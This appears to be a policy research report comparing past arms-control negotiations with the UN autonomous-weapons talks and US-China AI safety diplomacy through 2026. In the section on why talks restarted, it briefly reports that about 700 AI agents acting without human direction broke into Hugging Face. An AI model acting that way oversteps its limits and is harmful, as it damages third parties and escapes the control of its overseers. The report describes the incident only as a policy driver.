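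Khrushchev had refused three inspections a year, but under the 1987 INF Treaty Gorbachev accepted 13 years of inspections and a permanent American post outside a Soviet missile factory. Better instruments do not explain this change. A government that says it can never accept inspectors may therefore change its position under new leaders. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

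### Fissile material since 1995

Eisenhower proposed a treaty to stop the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, and several later presidents pursued it. The National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* (2010) concludes from declassified documents that the reasons they failed still applied in 2010. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a mandate to negotiate the treaty. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998, but negotiations have not resumed.

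The main dispute is over existing stocks of fissile material, because the mandate left open whether the treaty would cover them. Most nuclear powers want to limit only future production, because they already have more material than they need. Pakistan has less than India and says that stopping production now would make the gap permanent. *CD fails to adopt a programme of work for its 2015 session* (Gandenberger 2015) reports that in January 2015 several countries spoke in favour of a work programme that included the negotiations, and Pakistan blocked it.

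Pakistan rejects the blame. Its ambassador once told the General Assembly, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported, that the Conference had no consensus on nuclear disarmament or any of its other main subjects either. This is a fair point, because before Pakistan became the main objector, China had insisted on parallel talks about weapons in space and the United States had refused them. If Pakistan gave way, another member might well object, since the consensus rule lets a government keep its own doubts to itself while others block.

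The treaty was no nearer in 2026. According to CISS (2026), a think tank in Islamabad, the United States complained in the Conference that China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that had not declared a halt to producing fissile material for weapons. At that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, drafters removed a passage on dismantling or converting fissile-material plants, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. In August Pakistan took over the presidency of the Conference for the rest of the session and had to get members to agree on an annual report. Its ambassador blamed the deadlock on disagreement among members rather than on the Conference itself, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026).

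After 31 years, the talks on fissile material have produced only a mandate. Fearon's model assumes that delay hurts both sides, but Pakistan gains from delay because it goes on producing fissile material, and the countries that stopped long ago lose little. Leaving existing stocks out of the treaty would make it easier to verify and more attractive to the large powers, but it would not end the deadlock because Pakistan objects to leaving them out.

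### Landmines, 1995 to 1997

In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states now discuss autonomous weapons, met to strengthen its rules on landmines. Campaigners wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, but the parties decided by consensus, and in May 1996 they agreed only to tighter restrictions, such as requiring certain mines to switch themselves off.

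Canada invited the governments that favoured a landmine ban to Ottawa in October 1996. At the end of the meeting its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the other delegations by asking them to return and sign a treaty by December 1997. They wrote it in three weeks in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for a delay and an exception for Korea, did not get them, and left. In December 122 states signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not.

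Campaigners helped by presenting landmines as a humanitarian problem rather than a military one, with photographs of children who had lost limbs and a well-publicised visit to Angola by Diana, Princess of Wales. Most of the governments that signed also had little military need for the mines. The deadline was credible because the supporting governments could go ahead without the objectors.

The landmine treaty is binding, but it relies mainly on members' own reports to check compliance. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and even some countries outside the treaty have stopped exporting them. The ban had been a small burden on its members, but between December 2025 and February 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

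### When a new forum helps

Moving talks to a forum without a veto helped with landmines, partly helped with the test ban, and would probably do little for fissile material. It helps more when a treaty depends less on the countries that object. A country can clear its own mines and protect its own people whatever Russia does. The test ban needed the nuclear powers, and in 1996 the five recognised ones supported the text, so the UN General Assembly could adopt it despite India's objection. But the treaty required India's ratification to enter into force, which undid much of the benefit of bypassing its veto. A fissile-material treaty without the countries still producing for weapons would bind mainly those that have already stopped.

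Binding limits on advanced AI need the agreement of the United States and China, which train most of the leading models. In another forum, a majority could write a treaty quickly, which would end the deadlock for the states that signed it but not between those two countries. The case for moving the autonomous-weapons talks to another forum is stronger, because many armies could use such weapons and a ban might still influence states that didn't sign it.

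### Fishing subsidies, 2001 to 2025

Governments subsidize fuel, boats and engines, which helps fleets catch more fish than the sea can replace. Researchers estimated the harmful part of these subsidies at about $22 billion in 2018. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed to negotiate limits in November 2001. Hardly anyone denied that overfishing was a problem, but a government that cut its subsidies alone would leave more fish for other countries' fleets. The WTO also works by consensus, and for years the fishing talks were tied to the wider Doha Round, which was itself stuck.

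World leaders promised in 2015 to end the worst fishing subsidies by 2020, but negotiators missed that deadline, as they had missed others. The hardest dispute was over exemptions for developing countries. India, for example, wanted a 25-year exemption so its fishermen could catch up with those in richer countries that had already built their fleets with public money.

WTO ministers reached an agreement on fishing subsidies in June 2022, after more than 20 years of talks. It bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overexploited stocks, and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no organisation regulates. It leaves out most of the subsidies that build up fleets, which the talks were originally meant to address. Ministers did not agree on the full version even though the WTO badly needed a success, was embarrassed by missing its deadline, and had a new director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala,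 who had made the agreement a priority.

The agreement then needed acceptance by two-thirds of the members, and took effect in September 2025. It will lapse after four years unless members adopt broader rules or decide to keep it. That clause was meant to force members to agree on the broader rules, but governments that want to keep their subsidies could instead wait for the agreement to lapse.

The fishing subsidies talks may be a better guide to the commercial side of AI than the arms talks. The activity makes money, most states take part in it, and each would like the others to stop first. The damage also builds up without a single frightening event. If the dispute over AI limits turns out to be mainly economic, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* suggests, even wide agreement about the danger may not bring a treaty soon.

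### The five cases compared

The test-ban talks have two rows because negotiations on the limited ban and the full ban ended at different times. The number in the last column is the level of agreement.

| Talks | Time to agreement | Main dispute | Pressure that counted most | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited test ban | 1958–63, under 5 years | On-site inspections | Missile crisis and fear of fallout | Binding treaty without inspections (3) |
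| Full test ban | 1958–96, 38 years | Inspections, later disarmament | End of the Cold War | Treaty text adopted by vote, still not in force (3) |
| Missiles in Europe | 1981–87, 6 years | Which missiles to count, and missile defence | American deployment, then Gorbachev | Binding limits with inspections until 2019 (4) |
| Fissile material | 1995 to now, 31 years | Existing stocks | None strong enough | Mandate only (1) |
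| Landmines | 1995–97, about 2 years | Ban or restrictions | Campaigners and Canada's deadline | Binding treaty without the largest military powers (3) |
| Fishing subsidies | 2001–22, over 20 years | Exemptions for developing countries | Missed UN deadline and the WTO's need for a success | Narrow binding treaty, in force from 2025 (3) |

Only the missile talks reached the fourth level, and they had just two parties. Supporters reached the quickest agreement after they stopped trying to include every country. Both results are consistent with Moser and Rose's finding that talks among fewer countries finish sooner, though six rows are far too few to test it.

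### Is the nuclear analogy any use for AI?

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. The usual reason for the comparison is the scale of the danger. Both technologies could harm whole societies, have peaceful uses, and give leading countries an advantage over their rivals. Nuclear arms control also has the longest record of hostile powers agreeing on limits they could verify.

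The parallel with AI looks closest for verification. A country needs advanced chips to train a leading model, much as it needs fissile material to build a bomb. Baker, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, thinks this could reduce the difficulty of verifying AI agreements to a level that nuclear inspectors have already handled, if governments prepare the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues, also in the review, note that chips are harder to find than fissile material because they are not radioactive, and that anyone can copy a trained model once it is published, unlike a bomb.

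Critics also raise broader objections to comparing AI with weapons. They argue that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the bomb, that software is harder to count than missiles, and that AI changes much faster than weapons do. They add that there has been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger.

Disagreement about the dangers of AI may not be the main thing holding up the AI talks, because agreement about the danger of nuclear weapons did not lead to agreed limits for years. In 1946, the year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. The superpowers did not sign a treaty limiting their nuclear tests until 18 years after the bombing.

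The speed of AI development seems the strongest objection to using these talks to estimate how long an AI deadlock will last, because a limit on computation would go out of date much sooner than the missile proposal that Reagan and Gorbachev returned to after six years. Companies would probably also prolong a deadlock, since they can resist a deal at home.

Hatz argues that the analogy between nuclear technology and AI is useful even if the two are not alike. Researchers can draw on it for a vocabulary of rivalry and deterrence, learn from plans that failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. Even learning what won't work for AI is useful. These are convincing reasons to study nuclear history, but they do little to support using it for forecasting, where a past case helps only if it resembles the present one in the things that affect timing.

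The review may also make the nuclear analogy look more useful than it is. Hatz included only works that draw on nuclear history and make recommendations for AI, so writers who considered the comparison and dropped it would not appear. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* relies on nuclear precedents partly because its readers know them and because using several analogies would complicate the argument. Those are good reasons for a writer, but they aren't evidence that the AI talks will follow the same course.

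Boudreaux and colleagues, also in the review, argue that the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. The American and Soviet governments agreed on the treaty more than 20 years after the first bomb. Some of the arms control that followed has since lapsed, including New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads and expired in February 2026.

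## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons since 2014

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for longer than the missile and landmine talks lasted combined. Over twelve years, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have renewed the talks on autonomous weapons every time a mandate ran out. They have agreed on a fair amount of wording, but never on whether any new rule should be binding.

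### From informal meetings to a draft text

The parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which they have reconvened every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's early work produced eleven guiding principles. In November 2023 the parties gave it the narrower task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind. Diplomats use "instrument" for any agreed document, binding or not, so both supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept the word.

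This was the group's first three-year mandate, and the parties asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. It finished on the last evening of its last session, in September 2026.

Meanwhile, the Convention's ordinary business was going badly. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the annual meeting's rules of procedure unless the other parties restricted observers, so the parties met informally, as Varella reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). The next annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks.

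The group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft that delegations revised from session to session. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) records that by December 2025 they had provisional consensus on parts of it, but that nothing was final until the whole text was agreed. Any delegation could therefore reopen any sentence in the final week. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat said that the American position had hardened over the previous six months, and the United States formally approached at least six governments to win support for it.

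The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report includes the first agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon, which the American delegation said had long eluded the group. The description depends on what a weapon can do rather than what its designers intended, since otherwise a government could exempt a drone by saying it was built for human operators. It covers a weapon that can search for a class of targets, such as tanks, and choose among them, but not one that can attack only a particular formation that officers have already picked out.

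The states also agreed that obeying the laws of war requires human control and judgement, and that nobody can pass responsibility to a machine. But the final text omits the earlier requirements that these weapons be reliable, predictable and traceable, and that lawyers review them again after modifications. The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records several delegations complaining about these omissions at a meeting the following week. Turkey accepted the report but said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

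The group made real progress on definitions, but it remained as deadlocked as before on the main dispute, whether to adopt a treaty with binding rules. Russia told the September meeting that its position was unchanged and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. The United States had moved further away from such rules.

Austria warned at the same meeting that another round of discussion would settle nothing. The delegate from the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that the group had completed its task and should now negotiate.

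### The Review Conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty had two proposals ready before the conference opened. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for 25 days of negotiation in 2027 on a new protocol, as Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). A protocol is a binding annex to the Convention, which has five. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

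Russia stalled the conference on its first day, 16 November, in a dispute over the rights of observers, mainly those of the European Union, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegations got round the objection by negotiating informally in private. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), which draws on reporting by NPR and Politico.

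Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a protocol.

The supporters' proposal shrank over the last two days. The stages in the table come from Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

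| Date | Draft mandate under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
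| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions, with its legal force left open |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account may be harder on Russia and the United States than a neutral one would be. But Stanciuc's sources describe the same retreat, and the final wording is not in dispute.

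Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised "negotiations" of any kind. Whether this was true or a bargaining tactic, it worked, because the supporters had only hours left. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions for fear of leaving with nothing. Russia and the United States could accept a conference that produced nothing, so they could hold out longer.

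Russia and the United States did make concessions. In September Russia had wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, and the United States had just asked for five years. They accepted a two-year limit and a group that has to write a document.

The group will meet in 2027 and 2028. The states will decide whether the text is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the group has finished drafting it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Secretary-General Guterres had hoped for a binding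 deal by the end of the year.

The November decision is at the first level of agreement. The September report nearly reaches the second, because it contains substantive statements that every party accepted. But the parties wrote it as material for a later document and said it did not prejudge later discussions, so counting it as a finished non-binding text would be generous.

The parties have renewed or upgraded the group's mandate every time, both in friendlier years and during the war in Ukraine. If the group has not finished in 2028, they will probably give it more time.

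### Why large majorities have not produced a treaty

Support for negotiations grew while the talks were stalled. A General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons won 156 votes in 2025. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the Assembly's First Committee for a resolution asking the Convention's parties to start negotiating an instrument, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine states abstained.

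Campaigners use other counts, which measure different things. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) lists 130 countries that favour a binding instrument. By August, more than 70 countries, including 66 parties to the Convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. The conference count of 98 covers states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

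Fewer governments take a position when it commits them to more. The October resolution called for "an instrument", which need not be binding. Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey resisted binding rules in Geneva three weeks later, but none of them had voted against the resolution. Governments can easily show support by voting in New York, because the result does not oblige anyone to negotiate.

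Under the consensus rule, any party can block a treaty mandate, so the number of supporters hardly matters. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of letting a mandate through, the chance that nobody blocked it would be 0.99 to the power of 128, or about 28%. With a 95% chance each, it would be about one in 700.

Real governments do not decide independently, and most of the 128 would almost certainly never block. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the director of Stop Killer Robots put the number of resisting states at about a dozen, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Winning over another ten friendly governments would therefore barely raise the chance of a mandate. Winning over Russia would help, but it might not be enough.

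As in the fissile-material talks, reluctant states can stay quiet while others block a treaty. If Russia and the United States stopped blocking it, Turkey or India might have to do so instead. The five votes against the October resolution are therefore a poor guide to how many governments would block a treaty.

### Are the main military powers ready?

To judge whether talks are ripe for agreement, the four questions to ask are whether each party thinks it cannot win, finds the deadlock painful, thinks a negotiated solution is possible and has leaders who can commit it to a deal.

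The United States set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference, so it presumably expects the weapons to improve its position. The lack of a treaty does it little harm, and it favors voluntary guidelines, which the treaty's supporters don't regard as a solution. Its leaders would also struggle to get a binding protocol ratified, because the Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds majority. The principle of human control is not the obstacle, since Trump and Xi had reportedly just endorsed a version of it.

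Russia is fighting a war in Ukraine, where, according to Stop Killer Robots, autonomous weapons have already reached the battlefield. Its delegate said in September that such weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm to civilians. Russia has no reason to give them up during the war, and blocking a conference brings it only some criticism. It could probably get a deal approved at home if it wanted one, because its legislature would not resist the president.

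China's position is less clear. It did not vote against the October resolution, and it said at the September meeting that it supported the continuous development of rules. But it insisted on a mandate that every party could accept, which left the decision to Russia and the United States. As long as they object, China does not have to show whether it would accept a binding treaty. India was more open about its doubts. It asked for enough time to keep deliberating, warned against stigmatising new technology, and pointed out that states face different security conditions.

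Even a government that wanted limits would have trouble checking that its rivals followed them. Inspectors could count missiles in the 1980s, but whether a drone needs an operator's approval to fire can depend on its software, which an army could change overnight.

So the conflict does not look ripe for settlement. It resembles Zartman's soft and stable stalemate, in which the parties that could end the deadlock are comfortable with it and those in a hurry cannot force them to act. This would change only if the harm reached leaders in Washington, Moscow or Beijing, which might happen if armed groups used cheap autonomous drones against the major powers' own cities. An end to the war in Ukraine could also make Russia more flexible, but it could just as easily leave Russia with a large arms industry to protect.

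A change of leader mattered in the missile talks, but the United States is not due to have a new president before the group reports in 2028, because President Trump's term runs until January 2029. Unless the states postpone their decision, the administration that asked for five more years will still be in office when they make it.

Waiting may also make a treaty harder to get if, in Fearon's terms, the stake is growing faster than the cost of delay. Armies would lose more under a ban with each year they spend building autonomous weapons into their plans, while the harm from having no treaty falls mostly on civilians in war zones. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, made a simpler version of this point at the conference, saying that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

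### Staying in Geneva or moving elsewhere

The main argument for keeping the talks in the Convention is that the military powers take part in them. South Korea, Japan, India and Singapore all made this argument in September. Singapore added that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the states that make and use these weapons. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also warned against moving the talks elsewhere. The Geneva talks produced the agreed description of an autonomous weapon, which a rival forum might have to debate again.

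The parties might well agree on a non-binding text in Geneva by 2028, because the United States says it wants guidelines. A binding protocol looks much less likely. The last one, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003, and Russia and the United States want to keep the talks in Geneva, perhaps partly because they have a veto there.

Supporters could also use Article 8 of the Convention, which lets a state propose a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who must call a conference if a majority of the parties agree. A majority is 65 states, and 66 have said they are ready to negotiate on the group's draft. But saying this in a consensus forum is easier than backing a conference that the United States and Russia oppose, and some of the 66 would probably hesitate after the retreat in November. The Convention also requires such a conference to adopt protocols "in the same manner as this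 Convention", so opponents could argue that it too needs consensus.

The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote. It did so for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states adopted in 2017 without any nuclear-armed country. In October, 163 states voted to call for negotiations in Geneva, but some of them would not vote to move the talks to New York. India in particular objects to parallel sets of rules.

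A group of willing states could also write a treaty on its own, as Canada and its partners did with landmines. Such a treaty might restrain the many armies that buy drones rather than design them, and it could make some exporters more careful. But the military case for it is weaker than it was for landmines, because the war in Ukraine has convinced many armies that they need more drones and fewer people operating them. The countries closest to Russia, five of which have just left the landmine treaty, would probably not join.

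Either move could produce a binding treaty within two or three years of a decision to leave, far sooner than the Geneva talks seem likely to. The treaty would be a break at the third level, but only for the states that joined. Its value depends on whether it matters more to bring many armies under a ban or to include the most capable ones. Stop Killer Robots told governments in August that starting negotiations mattered more than where they took place, and Løvold concluded after the conference that serious states would have to go elsewhere.

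The governments have been more cautious. They accepted a weak mandate rather than none, which suggests that most are not ready to leave the Geneva talks. They have also given themselves a reason to put off that decision until 2028, because it would be awkward to open a rival negotiation while they are still drafting a text in Geneva.

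## Government talks on AI safety since 2023

Any of the 128 states in the Geneva weapons talks can block a decision. The United States and China train most of the leading AI models and need only each other's consent to limit them, so a consensus rule does not explain why they have agreed on so little. Their officials first met about AI safety in 2024. After a gap of more than two years, they have made little progress and have only a mandate to keep talking and a plan for an emergency line. Larger groups of governments have signed several declarations in the meantime, but none limits what anyone may train.

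### One meeting in Geneva

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and each side published its own account. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions, the most important of which are the export controls that keep the best AI chips out of China.

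*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) argues that the United States and China came to the meeting with different aims. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign-policy officials who wanted the export controls lifted. The Americans would not trade chips for safety promises. A Chinese account, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), calls the same meeting constructive.

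In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The second round of AI talks never took place. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the channel for these talks went unused until 2026.

### Three presidential meetings in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On the way home he told an interviewer that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". On 19 May China's foreign ministry said the presidents had agreed to start government talks on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but not AI. About a week later, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the United States had still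 issued no statement to match China's.

A claim made by only one government is weak evidence of an agreement. After Trump's visit to Beijing, the White House reported a shared goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons, but Chinese statements did not confirm it, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Remarks to reporters are even weaker evidence. For example, Trump first said that chip controls had not come up in Beijing, then said that they had.

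On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Xi then visited Washington, and both governments announced that they would hold a regular AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

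Even then, the two governments differed over the name. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese list still uses the term "AI" (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). More importantly, neither government has explained which incidents would count or what each would have to tell the other.

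The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the agreement in similar terms. The same day, Trump told the wider meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

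China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails, the incident channel or the round of dialogue due that month. It presents the call to keep AI under human control as Xi's own remark rather than something he and Trump agreed on.

The account of the agreement on military AI comes from Bessent's remarks to CNBC the next day, and his wording varied. According to a Reuters report on bdnews24.com, he said humans should take part in "any military decisions" that involve AI, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picks its own targets would break the first version but could satisfy the second if an officer had ordered the operation. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained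 how the arrangement would work.

| Meeting | What both governments wrote down about AI | What one side claimed or a leader said | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No agreed text | Americans raised misuse, Chinese raised restrictions | 1 |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | | 2, on this point only |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing | China: talks will start. Trump: possible guardrails | 1, by China's account |
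| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | White House: both will say "super intelligence" | 1 |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing new | Trump: joint guardrails. Bessent: humans in military decisions | None beyond September |

The September lists are non-binding texts, but on AI they commit the governments only to hold talks and set up a communication channel. A published protocol for the incident channel would reach the second level. So would a sentence on military AI that appeared in both governments' accounts, like the one on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi agreed to in 2024.

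### Why the talks restarted

Fear of the newest models is one explanation. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Bessent called the recent advance a step change and warned American banks to prepare for AI-driven attacks. In July about 700 OpenAI agents, acting without human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later the United States proposed the incident channel. By then worries about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the presidents' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). This fits Druckman's finding that turning points in security talks usually follow outside events.

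Another possible explanation for the AI dialogue is that the two presidents meet often and need something to announce, and a dialogue is easy to agree to. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) forecast four Trump–Xi meetings in 2026 and suggested that Beijing aimed to prolong the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. The officials who negotiate tariffs also run the AI channel, and the Chinese list of September results places the AI dialogue between drug enforcement and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta.

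Trump and Xi also met in South Korea in October 2025, and no AI dialogue followed, so meetings alone cannot be the reason. By May, however, Bessent had become the main American voice on AI with China, after David Sacks, who had run AI policy in the White House, left that post in March. Singer adds that Chinese researchers had begun to take extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab ran its own tests for them, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's.

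Bessent said the United States could talk because it was ahead, and that China wanted guardrails because it was behind. If so, ripeness had little to do with why the talks restarted, because the American side felt it was in a strong position and not stuck.

All of this happened within a few months, so the timing doesn't show whether fear or the summits led to the talks. Fear probably explains the choice of subject, and the summits probably explain the willingness to announce something. If the trade truce broke down, talks held only to give summits something to announce would stop, while talks driven by fear might continue, as American and Soviet arms talks often did when relations were bad. A round of the AI dialogue held with no summit planned would be a good sign that the talks don't depend on summits.

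### Does either side think it cannot win?

For both Washington and Beijing, considered separately, the answers to the four questions about ripeness are slightly more favorable than they were for the weapons talks, except on the question of winning.

American officials say openly that the United States is ahead in AI and that they intend to keep it ahead. Bessent said in May that the Chinese were "substantially behind", and in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also thought that Chinese chips were probably many years behind. Private investment in AI is about 23 times larger in the United States than in China, according to Stanford University figures that Fudan University cites.

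Chinese leaders have good reason to expect the gap to close. In the same Stanford figures, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on a popular ranking in March 2026. Chinese-designed processors made up more than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025. Developers around the world also build on Chinese models because they are cheap or free to download. Researchers at Fudan University think Washington fears that China will be first to spread AI through its whole economy, even if an American company builds the most powerful model.

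Each government can believe it is winning the AI race because each can measure it differently. A war of attrition normally lasts until one side learns that it has misjudged its chances, but in the AI race a new model or chip factory can keep both sides hopeful for years. The Chinese government has the stronger reason to wait if it expects to bargain from a better position later.

### Who pays for the incidents?

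AI incidents have frightened officials in both countries, but so far they have mostly harmed companies. No leader lost his job, or even much popularity, over the Hugging Face break-in. Bessent fears attacks on banks, which could hurt a president directly by causing a financial panic. The deadlock hurts China more clearly, since without a deal it has no prospect of getting the best American chips. But a safety agreement would not change that unless it covered chips, and the United States has refused to include them.

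Governments can also draw opposite lessons from the same incident. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that two American chief executives, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, asked for shared international rules at the UN Security Council's September meeting on AI. It also reports that Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, told the meeting that safeguards in closed American models had blocked his team from using those models to defend the company, so it turned to an open Chinese model. An American official might conclude that powerful models need tighter control, and a Chinese one that they should be freely available.

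The American or Chinese government may itself be behind some incidents. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a largely automated spying campaign by hackers with links to China, which targeted about 30 organisations. After the Beijing summit, Trump said that Xi had raised American cyberattacks on China, and added, "what they do, we do too". Neither government is likely to report its own hackers on an incident line, so the line would be most useful for accidents and crimes by third parties.

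### Chips and distillation

The United States has softened its position on chip sales to China since 2024, but not in exchange for anything on safety. In May 2026 the Commerce Department allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each of Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200. Washington wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing. Chinese officials saw a risk of tampering, and Beijing restricted the purchases. In November Bessent still described a "paucity of orders". According to BigGo Finance, the United States had tightened its chip rules just before the Shenzhen meeting.

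Singer argues that Washington should keep refusing to trade chips for safety commitments. China would keep any chips it received but could quietly drop a promise to test its models, and American officials might not find out for some time. However, relief from chip controls is the only thing China has consistently asked for, and it was still among Xi's main requests in September. If the United States never offers it, China has little reason to accept demanding terms. But the small number of H200 orders suggests that second-tier chips would not win much in return, so a real trade would probably have to include chips or chipmaking equipment that Congress does not want sold to China.

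The other dispute is over distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent proposed the incident channel, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this in "malicious campaigns", probably with their government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. The harm goes beyond the money involved, because a government that thinks its rival is already cheating will doubt that the rival would keep a promise to stop.

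Distillation could also be one of the easier issues to reach a deal on. American companies can study the questions sent to their own servers, so the United States could check at least part of a Chinese promise to stop distilling American models without sending inspectors, much as it could detect atmospheric nuclear tests from abroad. These checks could miss some distillation, since a distiller can spread its questions across many small accounts. No government has publicly proposed such a deal, and China would first have to stop denying that distillation happens on the scale the United States alleges.

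### Possible ways out

The incident channel is the most developed idea. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it requires the governments only to admit that they share weaknesses, not to trust each other. It would give them named contacts, emergency procedures and agreed categories of incident. These might stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

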